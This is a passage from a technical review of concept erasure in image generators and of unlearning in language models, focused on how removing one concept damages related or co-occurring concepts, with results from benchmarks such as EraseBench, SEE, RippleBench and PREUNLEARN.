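EraseBench also tests concepts that look like the target, such as tigers when "cat" is erased. Their average score was 85.0% in the original model. It fell by 2.3 points with UCE, 18.6 with MACE, 19.1 with ESD, 19.6 with Receler and 20.7 with AdvUnlearn. Partners lost about as much as lookalikes under UCE, MACE and ESD, but more under AdvUnlearn (23.9 points) and Receler (31.0).

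Artists' styles were more fragile. Erasing one painter lowered the scores for painters with a similar style by 8.0 points with UCE and 46.2 with Receler.

After the researchers erased "cat", "goat" or "seal" with any of the methods, CLIP still recognised every hot air balloon and every house, so these two unrelated concepts seemed unharmed. But two concepts are a small sample, and both are easy to recognise. ESD-u's 15-point loss on classes such as golf balls and parachutes, measured with a stricter classifier with 1,000 possible labels, suggests that erasure can also harm unrelated concepts.

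*EMMA* (2025), a benchmark that tests most of its erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, also found that concepts similar to the target were harder to keep than random ones. For instance, the models struggled to draw a motorbike after "bicycle" was erased. The original model drew similar and random objects equally well, so the difference came from the erasure.

### Image quality and human preferences

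A concept can remain recognisable while the picture gets worse. Amara and colleagues describe misplaced body parts, cropped objects, nonsensical text and blurred images after erasures. They rated the images with RAHF, a model trained on human ratings that scores freedom from visible distortions and aesthetic appeal separately.

Erasing "lock" lowered the distortion score for the related images from 85.2 to 78.9 with UCE, 72.8 with MACE and 66.2 with AdvUnlearn. The aesthetic score, originally 76.7, did not fall with any of the three. Erasing "cat" lowered both scores by at least seven points with every method. Someone who checked only the aesthetic score would therefore have missed the damage from erasing "lock".

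The researchers also had Gemini 1.5 write questions about each prompt and answer them from the image. One prompt described a tiger on a rocky outcrop, surrounded by mountains and a blue sky. After MACE erased "cat", the tiger was missing, although other parts of the scene were still correct. Across four erased targets ("cat", "goat", "goldfish" and the style of Van Gogh), the average score for kept concepts fell from 77.6 to 74.3 with UCE, 68.6 with AdvUnlearn and 67.9 with MACE. Of these targets, only "cat" also appears in a "binomial" pair.

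People noticed the damage even with UCE, the gentlest method. Eleven participants compared 50 pairs of images of concepts that should have survived, one from the original model and one from the edited model. They preferred the original for overall quality and lack of distortions. They also preferred it for how well the image matched its label, but more of those answers were neutral. A second study with nine new participants gave similar results for AdvUnlearn. Both studies were small, and the first was designed mainly to test visually similar concepts, so they provide little evidence about partners in particular.

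### Protecting related concepts

How well a retain set protects other concepts depends on what it contains. Amara and colleagues found that the quality of kept concepts dropped sharply without a retain set. Adding unrelated concepts to the set, such as a house, an elephant and a boat, did not prevent the distortions. Adding concepts that looked like the target improved the images, though not to their original quality, and as the researchers added more of them, the erased target gradually returned.

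The UCE formula produces the same conflict when two vectors overlap, as in the cup and saucer example. Paired concepts may cause a further problem. If the retain set contains "a saucer" and the original model tends to draw a cup on it, preserving the model's response to that prompt also preserves the cup. Amara and colleagues ran the test with visually similar concepts, so it is unclear how strongly this affects paired ones.

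They also varied the anchors to see whether this would reduce the damage. In their conclusion, they still list the best choice of retain and erasure sets as an open question.

### Limits of the paired tests

Ten pairs is a small sample, and in some pairs, such as cat and dog or pen and pencil, the partner also looks like the target.

Amara and colleagues also did not measure how often the concepts in each pair appear together in the training data, so their results can't show whether keys lost more than saucers because "lock" and "key" have a higher PMI. *GrOCE* criticizes earlier erasure methods more broadly, saying that they ignore co-occurrence patterns altogether.

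The results cover each everyday pair in only one direction, so they can't show whether erasing "cup" affects saucers more than erasing "saucer" affects cups, as the caption counts suggest. Testing both directions would check this while keeping the pair's visual similarity constant. The two concepts would need similar scores before the erasure, because if the original model already draws one of them badly, that concept's score has less room to fall.

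The partner's score also doesn't measure leakage. If the cup was the concept removed, an image of a cup on a saucer could still count as a successful saucer.

### Side effects in the SEE dataset

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* tests a much wider range of concepts with a dataset called SEE. Its 5,056 prompts combine 79 everyday objects with sizes, colours and materials, as in "a small red wooden car". The researchers tested UCE, ESD, MACE and AdvUnlearn, plus two more methods, RECE and SPM. They generated four images per prompt and judged them with CLIP and three models that answer questions about pictures.

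For each erasure, every concept except the target and its variants counted as one to preserve. CLIP recognised 92% of these concepts in images from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. The figure fell to 67% after erasure with UCE and to between 53% and 58% with the other five methods. Recognition fell more for concepts whose text vectors were closer to the target's.

When the target was "cup", UCE, RECE, MACE and SPM all reduced recognition of cups, as measured by CLIP, from 92% to 10% or less. Recognition of wine glasses fell from 91% to 47% with UCE and to between 41% and 45% with the other three. Cups and wine glasses are both drinking vessels and also appear together on tables, so this result cannot separate the effect of similarity from that of co-occurrence either.

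UCE's losses here are much larger than in EraseBench or in its original tests, possibly because the targets and the kept concepts in SEE share descriptive words. After "blue couch" was erased, for example, none of the edited models could draw a blue chair, perhaps because the edit had also affected "blue". But this can't be the whole explanation, since erasing "large bed" also stopped the models from drawing a red clock. Given these conflicting results, UCE's small average loss in EraseBench is not a safe estimate for other concepts or prompts.

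The dataset also includes prompts that name the target together with an object to keep. After the target is erased, the kept object can still appear but take on attributes that the prompt gave to the target. For example, after "bench" was erased, a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird produced a wooden bird. CLIP found the target's attribute on the other object in 35% of images from the original model, 52% after UCE and 61% after SPM.

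Leakage was also common. After the researchers erased a whole category, such as vehicles, prompts for its members still produced images of it. For eight of the 11 categories, CLIP recognised the erased category in more than 80% of these images, whichever erasure method the researchers had used.

### Newer generators

The SEE results hardly changed on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1. After UCE, CLIP recognised 67% of the kept concepts in version 1.5 and 68% in version 2.1.

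Newer generators work differently, which affects the removal methods. Flow-matching models, such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, predict a velocity instead of noise. The velocity is the direction and speed at which to move the noisy image. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version of ESD's loss that uses these predictions. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), UCE can be applied to any generator with linear cross-attention matrices, but MACE does not work on autoregressive models, which generate an image piece by piece.

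*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) compares erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 3. Its own method, CeFlune, had an erasure rate of 96.8% and lowered a general measure of how well images match their prompts only from 25.4 to 24.8. ESD did worse on both measures. Another method, ConceptPrune, erased slightly more than CeFlune, but its general score was almost 10 points lower. These figures show that thorough erasure need not badly damage a newer generator, but they don't measure the effect on a target's partner separately from the effect on everything else.

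*Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) criticises most benchmarks for focusing on how strongly a method erases the target and doing little to test distinct concepts that are visually or contextually similar to it. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026), which proposes a method for flow-matching models, tests whether unrelated concepts are preserved by using captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. For many targets, it uses only 480 captions. If two of those captions mentioned a saucer, a generator that could no longer draw saucers would fail on 0.4% of the test.

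## Ways to protect the partner in image generators

Amara and colleagues found that adding unrelated concepts to a retain set did not stop erasure from distorting concepts close to the target. Later methods choose what to protect more carefully, or remove less of what the target shares with other concepts. They also differ in how much a developer must know in advance about a pair. Almost all the results below are for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

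### Finding the partners automatically

ReCARE, a method from Kim and colleagues, builds its own list of partners to protect. The developer supplies only the target's name and a prompt that produces it.

1. Stable Diffusion generates 500 images of the target, for instance from the prompt "a photo of a tench" (a freshwater fish). CLIP compares each image with every token in its vocabulary, and the program records the 50 closest. The 100 tokens that come up most often across the images become candidates.
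2. The program sorts the candidates into six clusters. It discards the cluster most similar to the target, which is likely to contain synonyms, and the cluster least similar to it, which is probably irrelevant.
3. It then checks the remaining tokens one at a time. Suppose that leaving a token out makes the average vector of its cluster point noticeably further away from the target. That token was pulling the cluster towards the target, so the program deletes it.

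Both filters measure distance from the target by the length of

e − (e · c) c

where c is the target's vector, scaled to length 1, and e is the vector of a token or the average of several. This is the part of e that would survive if a developer projected out the target. For nudity, the first filter is meant to catch words like "naked" and the irrelevant "scarlett", and the second to catch "stripped" and "body".

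Between 40 and 70 tokens usually remain. The list for nudity includes "person", "woman" and "figure", and the list for Van Gogh's style includes "stars", "moonlight" and "mountains". The list for tench includes "freshwater" and "bait", but also "perch" and "pike", which are other fish. The program doesn't count captions, so it can't distinguish concepts that accompany the target from those that only look like it. Protecting both kinds does no harm here, but a partner that CLIP doesn't detect in the images would be left unprotected.

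ReCARE then retrains the noise predictor to minimise L_erase + λ L_retain. The retain term puts each protected word into a simple prompt, such as "a photo of stars", and penalises any change from the original model's prediction. The erase term is

‖ ε_θ(z_t | target) − [ ε₀(z_t | protected words) − ε_erase ] ‖²

where ε₀ and ε_θ are again the original and new models' predictions, and ε_erase represents the target. The program estimates ε_erase from the target's name and from other inputs that still produce the target. ESD starts from the original model's prediction without a prompt and moves away from the target. ReCARE starts from the prediction for the protected words instead, so a prompt for a nude moves towards a person while moving away from nudity. The whole procedure took about half an hour on one H100 graphics processor.

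### People, stars and fresh water

Kim and colleagues scored one partner for each target. The score was the share of images in which CLIP ranked the partner above 80 unrelated everyday objects.

| Version of the model | Person (after erasing nudity) | Stars (after erasing Van Gogh's style) | Fresh water (after erasing tench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| ReCARE | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
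| ESD | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| UCE | 0.83 | 0.84 | – |
| MACE | 0.95 | 0.05 | – |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| STEREO | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.62 |

ReCARE kept all three partners at about their original level, and none of the three targets appeared in response to ordinary prompts. But for each target, at least one older method did nearly as well on both counts. MACE, for example, removed nudity completely on ordinary prompts and kept people at 0.95.

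The older methods that kept the partner were much weaker against deliberate attempts to recover the target. Such attempts brought nudity back in 62% of images after MACE, compared with 11% after ReCARE. AdvUnlearn and STEREO were designed to resist recovery, but they damaged images of people the most. ReCARE's main contribution is therefore showing that a method can resist recovery and still keep the partner.

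Using both filters raised the score for people only slightly, from 0.88 to 0.94. The filters had a larger effect on leakage, since deliberate attempts to recover the target succeeded 27% of the time without them and 11% with them. Protecting words too close to the target evidently helps preserve it.

Small changes in the anchor's wording can also affect how well the partner survives. Before designing ReCARE, the researchers gave STEREO different anchors while erasing nudity, then used a detector to look for people in images of "a person". The detector found a person in 64% of the images when the anchor was "person", and in 92% when it was "figure". The rate was 68% when the anchors were a list from GPT-5 of harmless things that often accompany nudity, such as beaches, saunas and yoga. A developer who only protects the partner by name may therefore get a worse result than one who tries several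 related words.

One weakness of these results is that they test words ReCARE was set to protect. "Person", "stars" and "freshwater" are all on its protected lists, as are the ten words in a further test on nudity, where ReCARE's average score was 0.95. The theory of unlearning suggests that protected examples can recover while new ones stay damaged, so a fair test would leave some partners off the lists and test those too.

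The scores also depend on which model judges the images. When Kim and colleagues replaced CLIP with SigLIP, a similar model, AdvUnlearn's score for people rose from 0.36 to 0.80, higher than the original model's 0.47, while ESD's fell from 0.89 to 0.23. The two methods swapped order, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that the ranking of methods stayed consistent. Counts by human annotators agreed well with CLIP, which is a reason to trust the CLIP scores more.

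Finally, the score for people changed erratically with the weight λ on the retain term. It was 0.85 at λ = 0.75, 0.94 at λ = 1.0 and 0.82 at λ = 1.5. If a larger weight does not reliably protect people better, differences of a few points between methods mean little.

### Removing only what the kept concepts don't share

ReCARE still trains against everything its estimate of the target contains, and relies on the retain term to limit the damage. Another approach is to find the part of the target that the kept concepts share and leave it alone. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) does this with the value vectors in cross-attention, which carry what each word adds to the image. The method runs during image generation and does not change the model's weights.

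It builds on AdaVD, an earlier method that records the target's value vector t and subtracts from every sufficiently similar vector v the part that lies along t. Upman and colleagues replace t with a different direction,

d = ( (1/M) BᵀB + γI )⁻¹ t

where the M rows of B are the value vectors of the concepts to keep, I is the identity matrix, and γ is a positive number. The inverse shrinks the parts of t that lie in directions the kept concepts use heavily. When γ is very large, d points in the same direction as t, and the method is the same as AdaVD. As γ approaches zero, d approaches the part of t that is perpendicular to every kept concept.

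In that limit, the kept concepts provably can't change. The update changes a vector v by subtracting a multiple of d proportional to d · v. If v is a kept vector, or any combination of kept vectors, it is perpendicular to d, so d · v is zero and nothing is subtracted. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) obtains the same guarantee by first removing the part of the erasure directions that the kept concepts explain. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) proves a similar result for an edit to the weights. If the developer protects only the main directions of the kept concepts, to leave room for the erasure, the guarantee weakens to an upper limit on the damage.

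The guarantee has a drawback, which can be seen in the cup and saucer example. Suppose their value vectors each have length 1 and a cosine of 0.8, "saucer" is the only kept concept, and the method acts at full strength on both words. The table gives the length of each vector afterwards.

| Direction removed | "Cup" | "Saucer" |
|---|---|---|
| Whole cup direction (AdaVD) | 0 | 0.60 |
| Adjusted direction, γ = 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.91 |
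| Only the part perpendicular to "saucer" | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Full protection leaves "saucer" unchanged, but "cup" keeps 80% of its length, all in the direction of "saucer". A prompt for a cup might then produce a saucer, which could be acceptable, or the later layers might still produce a cup from what remains.

In the experiments, too much protection did prevent erasure. Upman and colleagues tried to remove the actor Bruce Lee and used a CLIP score to measure how well the images matched his name. The score was about 31 in the original model, still 30 at γ = 0.1, and only 17 at γ = 0.2, so a developer can't count on a smooth trade-off between erasing and preserving.

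At well-chosen settings, the method improved on AdaVD in most comparisons. The researchers measured damage with FID, which compares the overall statistics of images from the edited model with those of images from the original. A lower FID means less change. When the method removed Bruce Lee, the FID for Tom Cruise was 5.9, compared with 13.1 for AdaVD. The method also erased Lee more thoroughly. When it removed Van Gogh's style, the FID for Caravaggio's style was 4.8, compared with 6.8 for AdaVD.

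Other results were less favourable. When the researchers removed Snoopy and Mickey Mouse together, more of Mickey remained than with AdaVD (a CLIP score of 22.6, compared with 19.9). When they removed only Snoopy, SpongeBob's FID was slightly better than with AdaVD, but his CLIP score fell from 27.3 to 22.7, while AdaVD left it unchanged. The paper treats that score as secondary, but a drop this large suggests that the images matched his name less well.

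The main difficulty for pairs is choosing which concepts to keep. In a smaller test on Bruce Lee, anchors chosen to be distinct from him gave a CLIP score of 17.2 and an FID for Tom Cruise of 6.5. Closely related anchors gave 22.9 and 10.0, which is worse on both measures. They shared so much with him that the method protected part of him too. A partner that overlaps strongly with its target may cause the same problem, but the developer needs to protect it. Upman and colleagues tested characters, painters and celebrities, which are similar to one another, but not pairs such as cup and saucer.

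Shi, Farashah and colleagues (2026) describe a related method in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. It weakens the target's directions, restores those of its neighbours, and then blanks out features only where traces of the target remain in the image. After they erased a breed of dog called the bluetick, none of its images were recognisable as blueticks, and other breeds kept 76% of their original accuracy. An earlier localized method kept 74% but left 28% of the blueticks recognisable. The new method finds neighbours by similarity of meaning and appearance, so for "cup" it might well protect mugs and bowls before saucers.

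### Training on matched images

The methods above work with words, but a developer can also use images to show the model what the partner looks like without the target. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains on pairs of images that are as alike as possible except for the target.

Each edit starts with an image that shows the target. For Van Gogh's style, an image generator redraws the whole scene realistically, keeping its outlines and depth, and makes ten versions of each of 100 images. For the singer Taylor Swift, it replaces only the face, in 50 images. For nudity, it adds clothes to 109 images. When an edit changes only part of an image, the program restores the original pixels everywhere else, so the surroundings are identical.

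Let z_src be the compressed version of the original image and z_ref that of the edited one. During training, the program adds noise ε to the original to get z_t = α_t z_src + σ_t ε, where α_t and σ_t set the proportions of image and noise. It then trains the model to predict

( z_t − α_t z_ref ) / σ_t = ε + ( α_t / σ_t ) ( z_src − z_ref )

instead of ε. If the model's prediction matches this, removing the predicted noise gives the edited image. The right-hand side shows why the method suits paired concepts. The correction to ordinary training depends only on the difference between the two images. Wherever they are identical, that difference is close to zero, and the model simply learns to reconstruct what is there.

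Suppose a developer edits a photograph of a cup on a saucer to show only the saucer. Gradient ascent on the original photograph would make the model worse at generating the whole scene, including the saucer. Training on the original and edited photographs as a pair would teach the model to remove the cup and keep the saucer, which directly breaks the association between them.

The model learns this both with the image's prompt and without any prompt, because a model trained only with prompts may still be able to draw the target. In a test on Van Gogh's style, attempts to recover it without a prompt succeeded 66% of the time when training used only prompts, and never when training used both. A further term protects everything else by keeping the new model's predictions for the edited images close to the original model's. On a large set of everyday captions, FID, which here compares generated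 images with real photographs, rose from 14.0 to 22.0 without this term, but only to 14.7 with it.

VisualErase removed Van Gogh's style completely on ordinary prompts, where the original model had produced it 76% of the time. It also eliminated nudity, although it sometimes covered the body with a blur instead of clothes.

Xiang and colleagues report only general measures of quality for the kept content, which can miss the loss of a partner. In Kim and colleagues' tests, MACE had a better FID than the original model after erasing Van Gogh's style (12.6 compared with 14.1), but its score for stars was 0.05. VisualErase is trained specifically to preserve partners and may do so very well, but this has not been tested.

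The method also requires an image editor that can remove the target and keep the partner. Xiang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5, a close relative of the model they were modifying. This is not a problem for adding clothes to a person, but an editor removing a cup from a saucer might put something cup-like back, because it was probably trained on the same kind of captions. The developer would have to check the edited images or photograph some bare saucers.

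### Choosing the substitute

Many erasure methods make the target's name produce something else, and the choice of substitute affects how far the damage spreads. In the earlier UCE example, the output for "saucer" moved by 73% of the distance between the original output for "cup" and the output for its substitute. With a substitute closer to "cup", that distance is shorter, so the output for "saucer" moves less.

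Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, tested this with 25 concepts in five groups, including dogs, vehicles and musical instruments. They generated 500 images per concept and counted an image as a success if the right label was among a classifier's top five predictions.

The researchers first erased concepts using an empty prompt as the substitute. This mostly damaged other concepts in the target's own group, and erasing one concept could harm a second more than erasing the second harmed the first. Two concepts, the oboe and the bell cote (a small shelter for church bells), got worse no matter which concept was erased. The original model had drawn them correctly only about 60% of the time, so concepts that a model draws unreliably may need protection even when they are unrelated to the target. The pattern was similar in Stable Diffusion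 2.1.

Bui and colleagues then erased one concept in each group with seven different substitutes:

- A synonym caused the least damage but also failed to erase the target properly.
- A closely related concept that was not a synonym preserved the others best while still erasing the target. Examples are a Clumber spaniel in place of an English springer, and a moving van in place of a garbage truck.
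- Unrelated concepts were no better than an empty prompt.

The remaining substitute was the name of the general category, such as "dog".

Their method, AGE, finds the substitute automatically. At each step it looks for the concept s that makes the following sum as large as possible, and then changes the weights to make the sum smaller:

‖ ε_θ(target) − ε₀(s) ‖² + λ ‖ ε_θ(s) − ε₀(s) ‖²

The first term is small for synonyms, so the search avoids them. The second is large for concepts that the erasure has already disturbed, usually the target's neighbours. The chosen concept is therefore both the substitute and a concept to preserve. In practice, the program searches over mixtures of concepts, which is faster than trying each one.

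In tests that erased five of ten object classes at once, the other five were recognisable in 95.6% of images after erasure with AGE, compared with 97.6% before. The next best method reached 79.9%, and UCE reached 49.5%. AGE erased the targets slightly less thoroughly than most of the other methods.

These ten classes seldom appear together, and AGE did less well on partners. In Kim and colleagues' tests, people scored 0.79 after AGE erased nudity, and stars scored 0.75 after it erased Van Gogh's style. Fresh water stayed at 0.95, but AGE had failed to remove the tench, which still appeared in 64% of images. A substitute that limits damage to similar concepts evidently protects partners less well.

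For a cup, the results suggest a substitute like "bowl", since "mug" is too close and "helicopter" too far. Another option is to use the partner as the substitute. Replacing "cup" with "saucer" would help the model keep drawing saucers, but "a cup on a saucer" might then produce two saucers. ReCARE's erase term is similar, because it moves the target towards a list of partners. Nobody has compared such substitutes on everyday pairs.

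### Forbidding the combination and keeping both members

Sometimes two concepts are objectionable only in combination. A developer may want a model that draws children and draws wine, but never draws children drinking wine. *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Nie, Yao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this, COGFD, and tests it on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

A language model lists other combinations with the same theme, such as boys drinking beer, and splits each into its separate concepts. A second language model checks the list. Training then pushes the image generator's prediction for each combination away from the original model's, while keeping its predictions for the separate concepts close to the original's. This applies only to the early steps of denoising, which settle the overall layout of an image.

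The effect depended on which steps were used for training. The researchers used a CLIP score to measure how well images matched their prompts. Training on the earliest quarter of the steps lowered the score for combinations from 33.1 to 22.4, but the score for the separate members only from 31.4 to 29.8. Training on the last quarter hardly affected the combinations. The early steps were also decisive in the iced coke example.

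Protecting the members explicitly was also necessary. When the program did not break the combinations down, the score for the members fell to 25.0.

In another test, the researchers erased combinations of an object and a painting style, such as a cat in the style of a sketch, until a classifier could recognise neither the object nor the style in images of that combination. They then generated images of combinations that shared either the object or the style with an erased one. The classifier recognised the object in 94% of these images after COGFD and 48% after ESD, and the style in 92% after COGFD and 41% after ESD. After SalUn, another erasure method, it recognised the object in 92% but the style in only 43%, apparently because SalUn had broken up the combination by damaging the style.

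The result shows that training can weaken the link between two concepts while leaving both largely intact. This may be easier for children and wine, which appear in training data far more often apart than together, than for a saucer, which seldom appears without a cup. COGFD's task also differs from removing a target concept, because a prompt for a cup alone should still produce a cup afterward.

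### When a protected partner brings the target back

The better a method protects the partner, the greater the risk that prompting for the partner will still produce the target. In *Erasing with Precision*, Fuchi and Takagi (2025) erased Van Gogh's style with SPM, a method that adds small removable modules to the model. When they then entered the prompt "A painting of starry night," the result was still in Van Gogh's style, although the prompt did not mention him. They attribute this to co-occurrence.

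The phrase "starry night" also names one of Van Gogh's best-known paintings, *The Starry Night*, so it partly refers to the target. A developer would want the model to draw a night sky full of stars, but not the one in that painting. A list of protected words can't easily express the difference. ReCARE's list for Van Gogh includes both "stars" and "starry", and its retain term trains the model to respond to them as the original model did. Kim and colleagues' partner score would also count stars painted in Van Gogh's style as a success.

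Nudity raises the same issue. Fuchi and Takagi cite an earlier finding that the prompt "model, an oil painting" produces a nude about 13% of the time. ReCARE's list of words to protect when removing nudity includes "model", "venus" and "goddess".

To see how common the problem is, Fuchi and Takagi erased 18 concepts with 11 methods. They then tested the methods on prompts that hint at a concept without naming it, which a language model wrote, keeping only those that had produced the concept in the original model. For four artists' styles, every method scored above 0.92 on prompts that named the artist, but only 0.18 to 0.58 on the indirect ones. The method that scored 0.58 ruined the model's other images, and the next best scored 0.42. The methods did better on indirect prompts for celebrities and copyrighted characters.

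These scores overstate the leakage. An image scores zero if it still has the artist's style. Otherwise, its score is its similarity to the original model's image. Since the original image was in the artist's style, successfully removing the style also lowers the score. The scores show that indirect prompts are harder than direct ones, but not how often the style came back.

Leakage through the partner does not always happen. *Unmasking the Veil* (2024) tested concept ablation with the prompts "Cafe terrace at night" and "Vase with 15 sunflowers", which describe well-known paintings by Van Gogh. Neither prompt brought back his style. The test was informal, based on sample images, and the different outcome could be due to the method or to the prompts.

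ReCARE's retain weight λ provides more direct evidence that protection can cause leakage. At the standard weight of 1.0, no ordinary prompt produced nudity. At 1.5, nudity returned in 1.6% of images, and deliberate attempts to recover it succeeded 31% of the time, up from 11%.

Most retain terms carry this risk because they copy the original model's response to a word. VisualErase's retain term uses edited images in which the target is absent, so the model must reconstruct a starry sky without Van Gogh's brushwork, or a saucer without a cup. A developer could add such images to another method's retain set. To test whether this works, they would need to check that each image generated for the partner shows the partner and not the target.

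## What happens to related knowledge when a language model unlearns

Text about one concept is hard to separate from text about another, because most sentences about one thing describe how it relates to something else. For example, the sentence "Marie Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel" belongs in the forget set if Marie Curie is the target, but it also contains facts about two other physicists that the model should keep.

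Some definitions of the forget set make it unavoidably overlap with the partner concept's training samples. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) defines the forget set as every training sample that contains the target's name. If the partner seldom appears without the target, as saucers seldom appear without cups, the forget set includes most of the partner's training samples.

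Unlearning can also damage a partner that isn't in the forget set, because damage spreads between similar representations. Most tests on language models check for this spread in knowledge chosen for its closeness in meaning, not for co-occurrence. *GONE* (2026) instead measures relatedness by counting steps in a knowledge graph, a network of facts in which a person and their birthplace are one step apart, whether or not texts often mention them together.

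### Three unlearning objectives

Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. It minimises

−L(forget set) + L(retain set)

where L is the average loss. In the version that Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, tested, the program draws one random retained example for each forgotten one.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) also makes the forget set less probable, but its steps shrink as it succeeds. It minimises the average over the forget set of

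(2/β) log( 1 + (p_θ / p₀)^β )

where p_θ and p₀ are the probabilities that the current and the original model assign to a text, and β is a positive number. Suppose β is 0.1 and unlearning has made each token of a 20-token answer ten times less likely. The push against that answer is then only about 2% as strong as under gradient ascent. Developers often add a retain term to NPO as well.

Representation misdirection (RMU) works on the vectors inside the model. It minimises

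‖ h_θ(forget) − c u ‖² + α ‖ h_θ(retain) − h₀(retain) ‖²

where h_θ and h₀ are the vectors in one layer of the current and the original model, u is a fixed random direction, c sets its length, and α sets the weight of the retain term. Text from the forget set ends up with meaningless vectors, while text from the retain set keeps its old ones.

None of these objectives distinguishes the target from the other words in a passage, so only the retain set can counteract the effect on those other words. If the sentence about the 1903 prize is in the forget set, gradient difference and NPO make "Becquerel" less likely along with the rest of the sentence, and RMU scrambles the vector for "Becquerel" too.

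### Early evidence from invented authors

Maini and colleagues reported in 2024 that unlearning does more damage to knowledge that is closer to the removed material. They trained Llama-2-7B on questions about 200 invented authors, then used gradient difference to make it forget ten of them. As it forgot these ten, its answers about the other invented authors also got much worse. Its answers about real authors worsened less, and its answers about general world facts hardly changed. The researchers called this "knowledge entanglement".

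Closeness in meaning may not be the only reason for this order. The model had learned all the invented authors in the same short round of training and the same question format, whereas it already knew the real authors. The experiment also can't show an effect of co-occurrence, because each question is about only one invented author.

When the researchers tried to make the model forget only two authors, it stayed useful, but a statistical test could still easily distinguish it from a model that had never been trained on them. When they tried to make it forget more authors, the models that the test could not distinguish were no longer usable.

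### How far the damage reaches

Rinberg, Bhalla and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measured damage at many distances from the target. They started from the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge that could help someone make weapons. A language model reduced these to 584 topics, such as anthrax. For each topic, a search program ranked the 1,000 Wikipedia articles closest in meaning, and the language model wrote five multiple-choice questions about each article. This produced 352,961 different questions. The rank of an article serves as its distance from the topic, as in this example for the influenza B virus:

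| Rank | Examples |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | Influenza A virus, H3N2 |
| 10–50 | Avian influenza, viral pneumonia |
| 50–100 | Rhinovirus, enterovirus |
| 100–250 | Virus-like particle, positive-strand RNA virus |
| 250–500 | Herd immunity, DNA sequencing |
| 500 and above | European Sky Shield Initiative, lists of films |

The researchers then tested eight versions of Llama3-8B-Instruct, each unlearned with a different method. At rank 1, gradient difference and TAR (which is designed to stop others from training the knowledge back in) reduced accuracy by more than 25% relative to the original model. Other methods, including RMU with added adversarial training, caused smaller losses. Accuracy recovered with distance, but some loss remained beyond rank 50. On unrelated topics, gradient difference and TAR still caused large losses, while two other methods came close to the original accuracy. One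 of these, PB&J, projects out the target's directions while preserving those of the kept concepts.

The researchers also compared the methods at ranks 1, 50 and 500 throughout training. Methods that caused more forgetting near the target generally caused more forgetting far from it too, so part of the milder methods' advantage may come from weaker forgetting overall.

The pattern may depend more on the method than on the model. Rinberg and colleagues repeated the test on Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and a compressed Yi-34B using ELM, which trains a model to imitate one that lacks the knowledge. The curves of lost accuracy were nearly identical to the one for Llama. RMU was the only other method they tried on a second base model, Zephyr-7B.

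Some of the loss at high ranks may come from articles that are close to another unlearning target. All the topics are targets at once, so the same article can be close to one and far from another, and its loss counts at both distances. For example, an article at rank 600 for anthrax may have lost accuracy because it is at rank 5 for smallpox. On average, each question enters the results nearly eight times.

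The ranking also mixes similarity with association. One of the closest articles to the 2001 anthrax attacks is about Bruce Ivins, the scientist the FBI held responsible. Articles about the man and the attacks share many words, even though the two are not similar things. Rinberg and colleagues mention co-occurrence as a possible cause of collateral damage but do not measure it.

Paid workers agreed with the ranking in 85% to 97% of cases when one article was in the top ten and the other was far away. When both were far away, agreement fell to about 50%, so small differences in rank mean little.

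### Predicting the damage from the texts

In *PREUNLEARN*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) grouped ordinary Wikipedia passages into ten topics by similarity of meaning and built 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. They then used three methods to unlearn each set separately from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

Damage was measured by perplexity, which rises as the model assigns a text lower probability. After gradient ascent on Llama, perplexity was 5.20 times its original value on the forget set, 3.80 times on other passages from the same topic, and 2.42 times on the other topics. NPO and UNDIAL, which trains a model to copy its own earlier predictions with the forgotten words made less likely, raised perplexity on the forget set by only 5% to 65%. The increase was again largest on the forget set, smaller on other passages from the same topic, and smallest on the other topics.

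These figures overstate the loss of usable knowledge. In a multiple-choice test of the Llama models after gradient ascent, accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on the forgotten passages, 3.6 on the same topic and 2.9 on other topics. The drop was less than one point larger for related knowledge than for unrelated knowledge.

Different forget sets caused different amounts of damage under identical settings, so the researchers tried to predict it before unlearning. For a forget set f and another set of passages e, they predicted

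ρ = log(increase in perplexity on e) / log(increase in perplexity on f)

where each increase is the perplexity after unlearning divided by the perplexity before. A value of 0 means that the other passages are unharmed, and 1 means that they suffer as much as the forget set. The average figures for gradient ascent on Llama correspond to about 0.81 for the same topic and 0.54 for other topics.

The predictors used 80 features of the two sets of texts, including their similarity, length and vocabulary. On a topic absent from their training data, the best predictor for each combination of model and method explained between 58% and 89% of the variation in ρ. These figures slightly overstate performance, because the best of three predictors was chosen after the test. The strongest single feature was the distance between the average text vectors of the two sets.

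It is less certain how well the predictions rank the risks, because Su and colleagues report two different rank correlations for UNDIAL on Llama, 0.59 in one place and at least 0.86 in another, apparently for the same kind of test.

The features do not include how often the concepts in the two sets appear together in training data. Adding pointwise mutual information (PMI) would be an easy way to test whether co-occurrence predicts damage beyond what similarity explains.

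### Facts that also appear in the forget set

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the forget set contains knowledge that the model should keep. Their benchmark, DUSK, consists of five documents about invented professors, each written in a different style, such as an interview or a list. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, and each document has 12 more of its own. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B on all five documents and then made it forget one.

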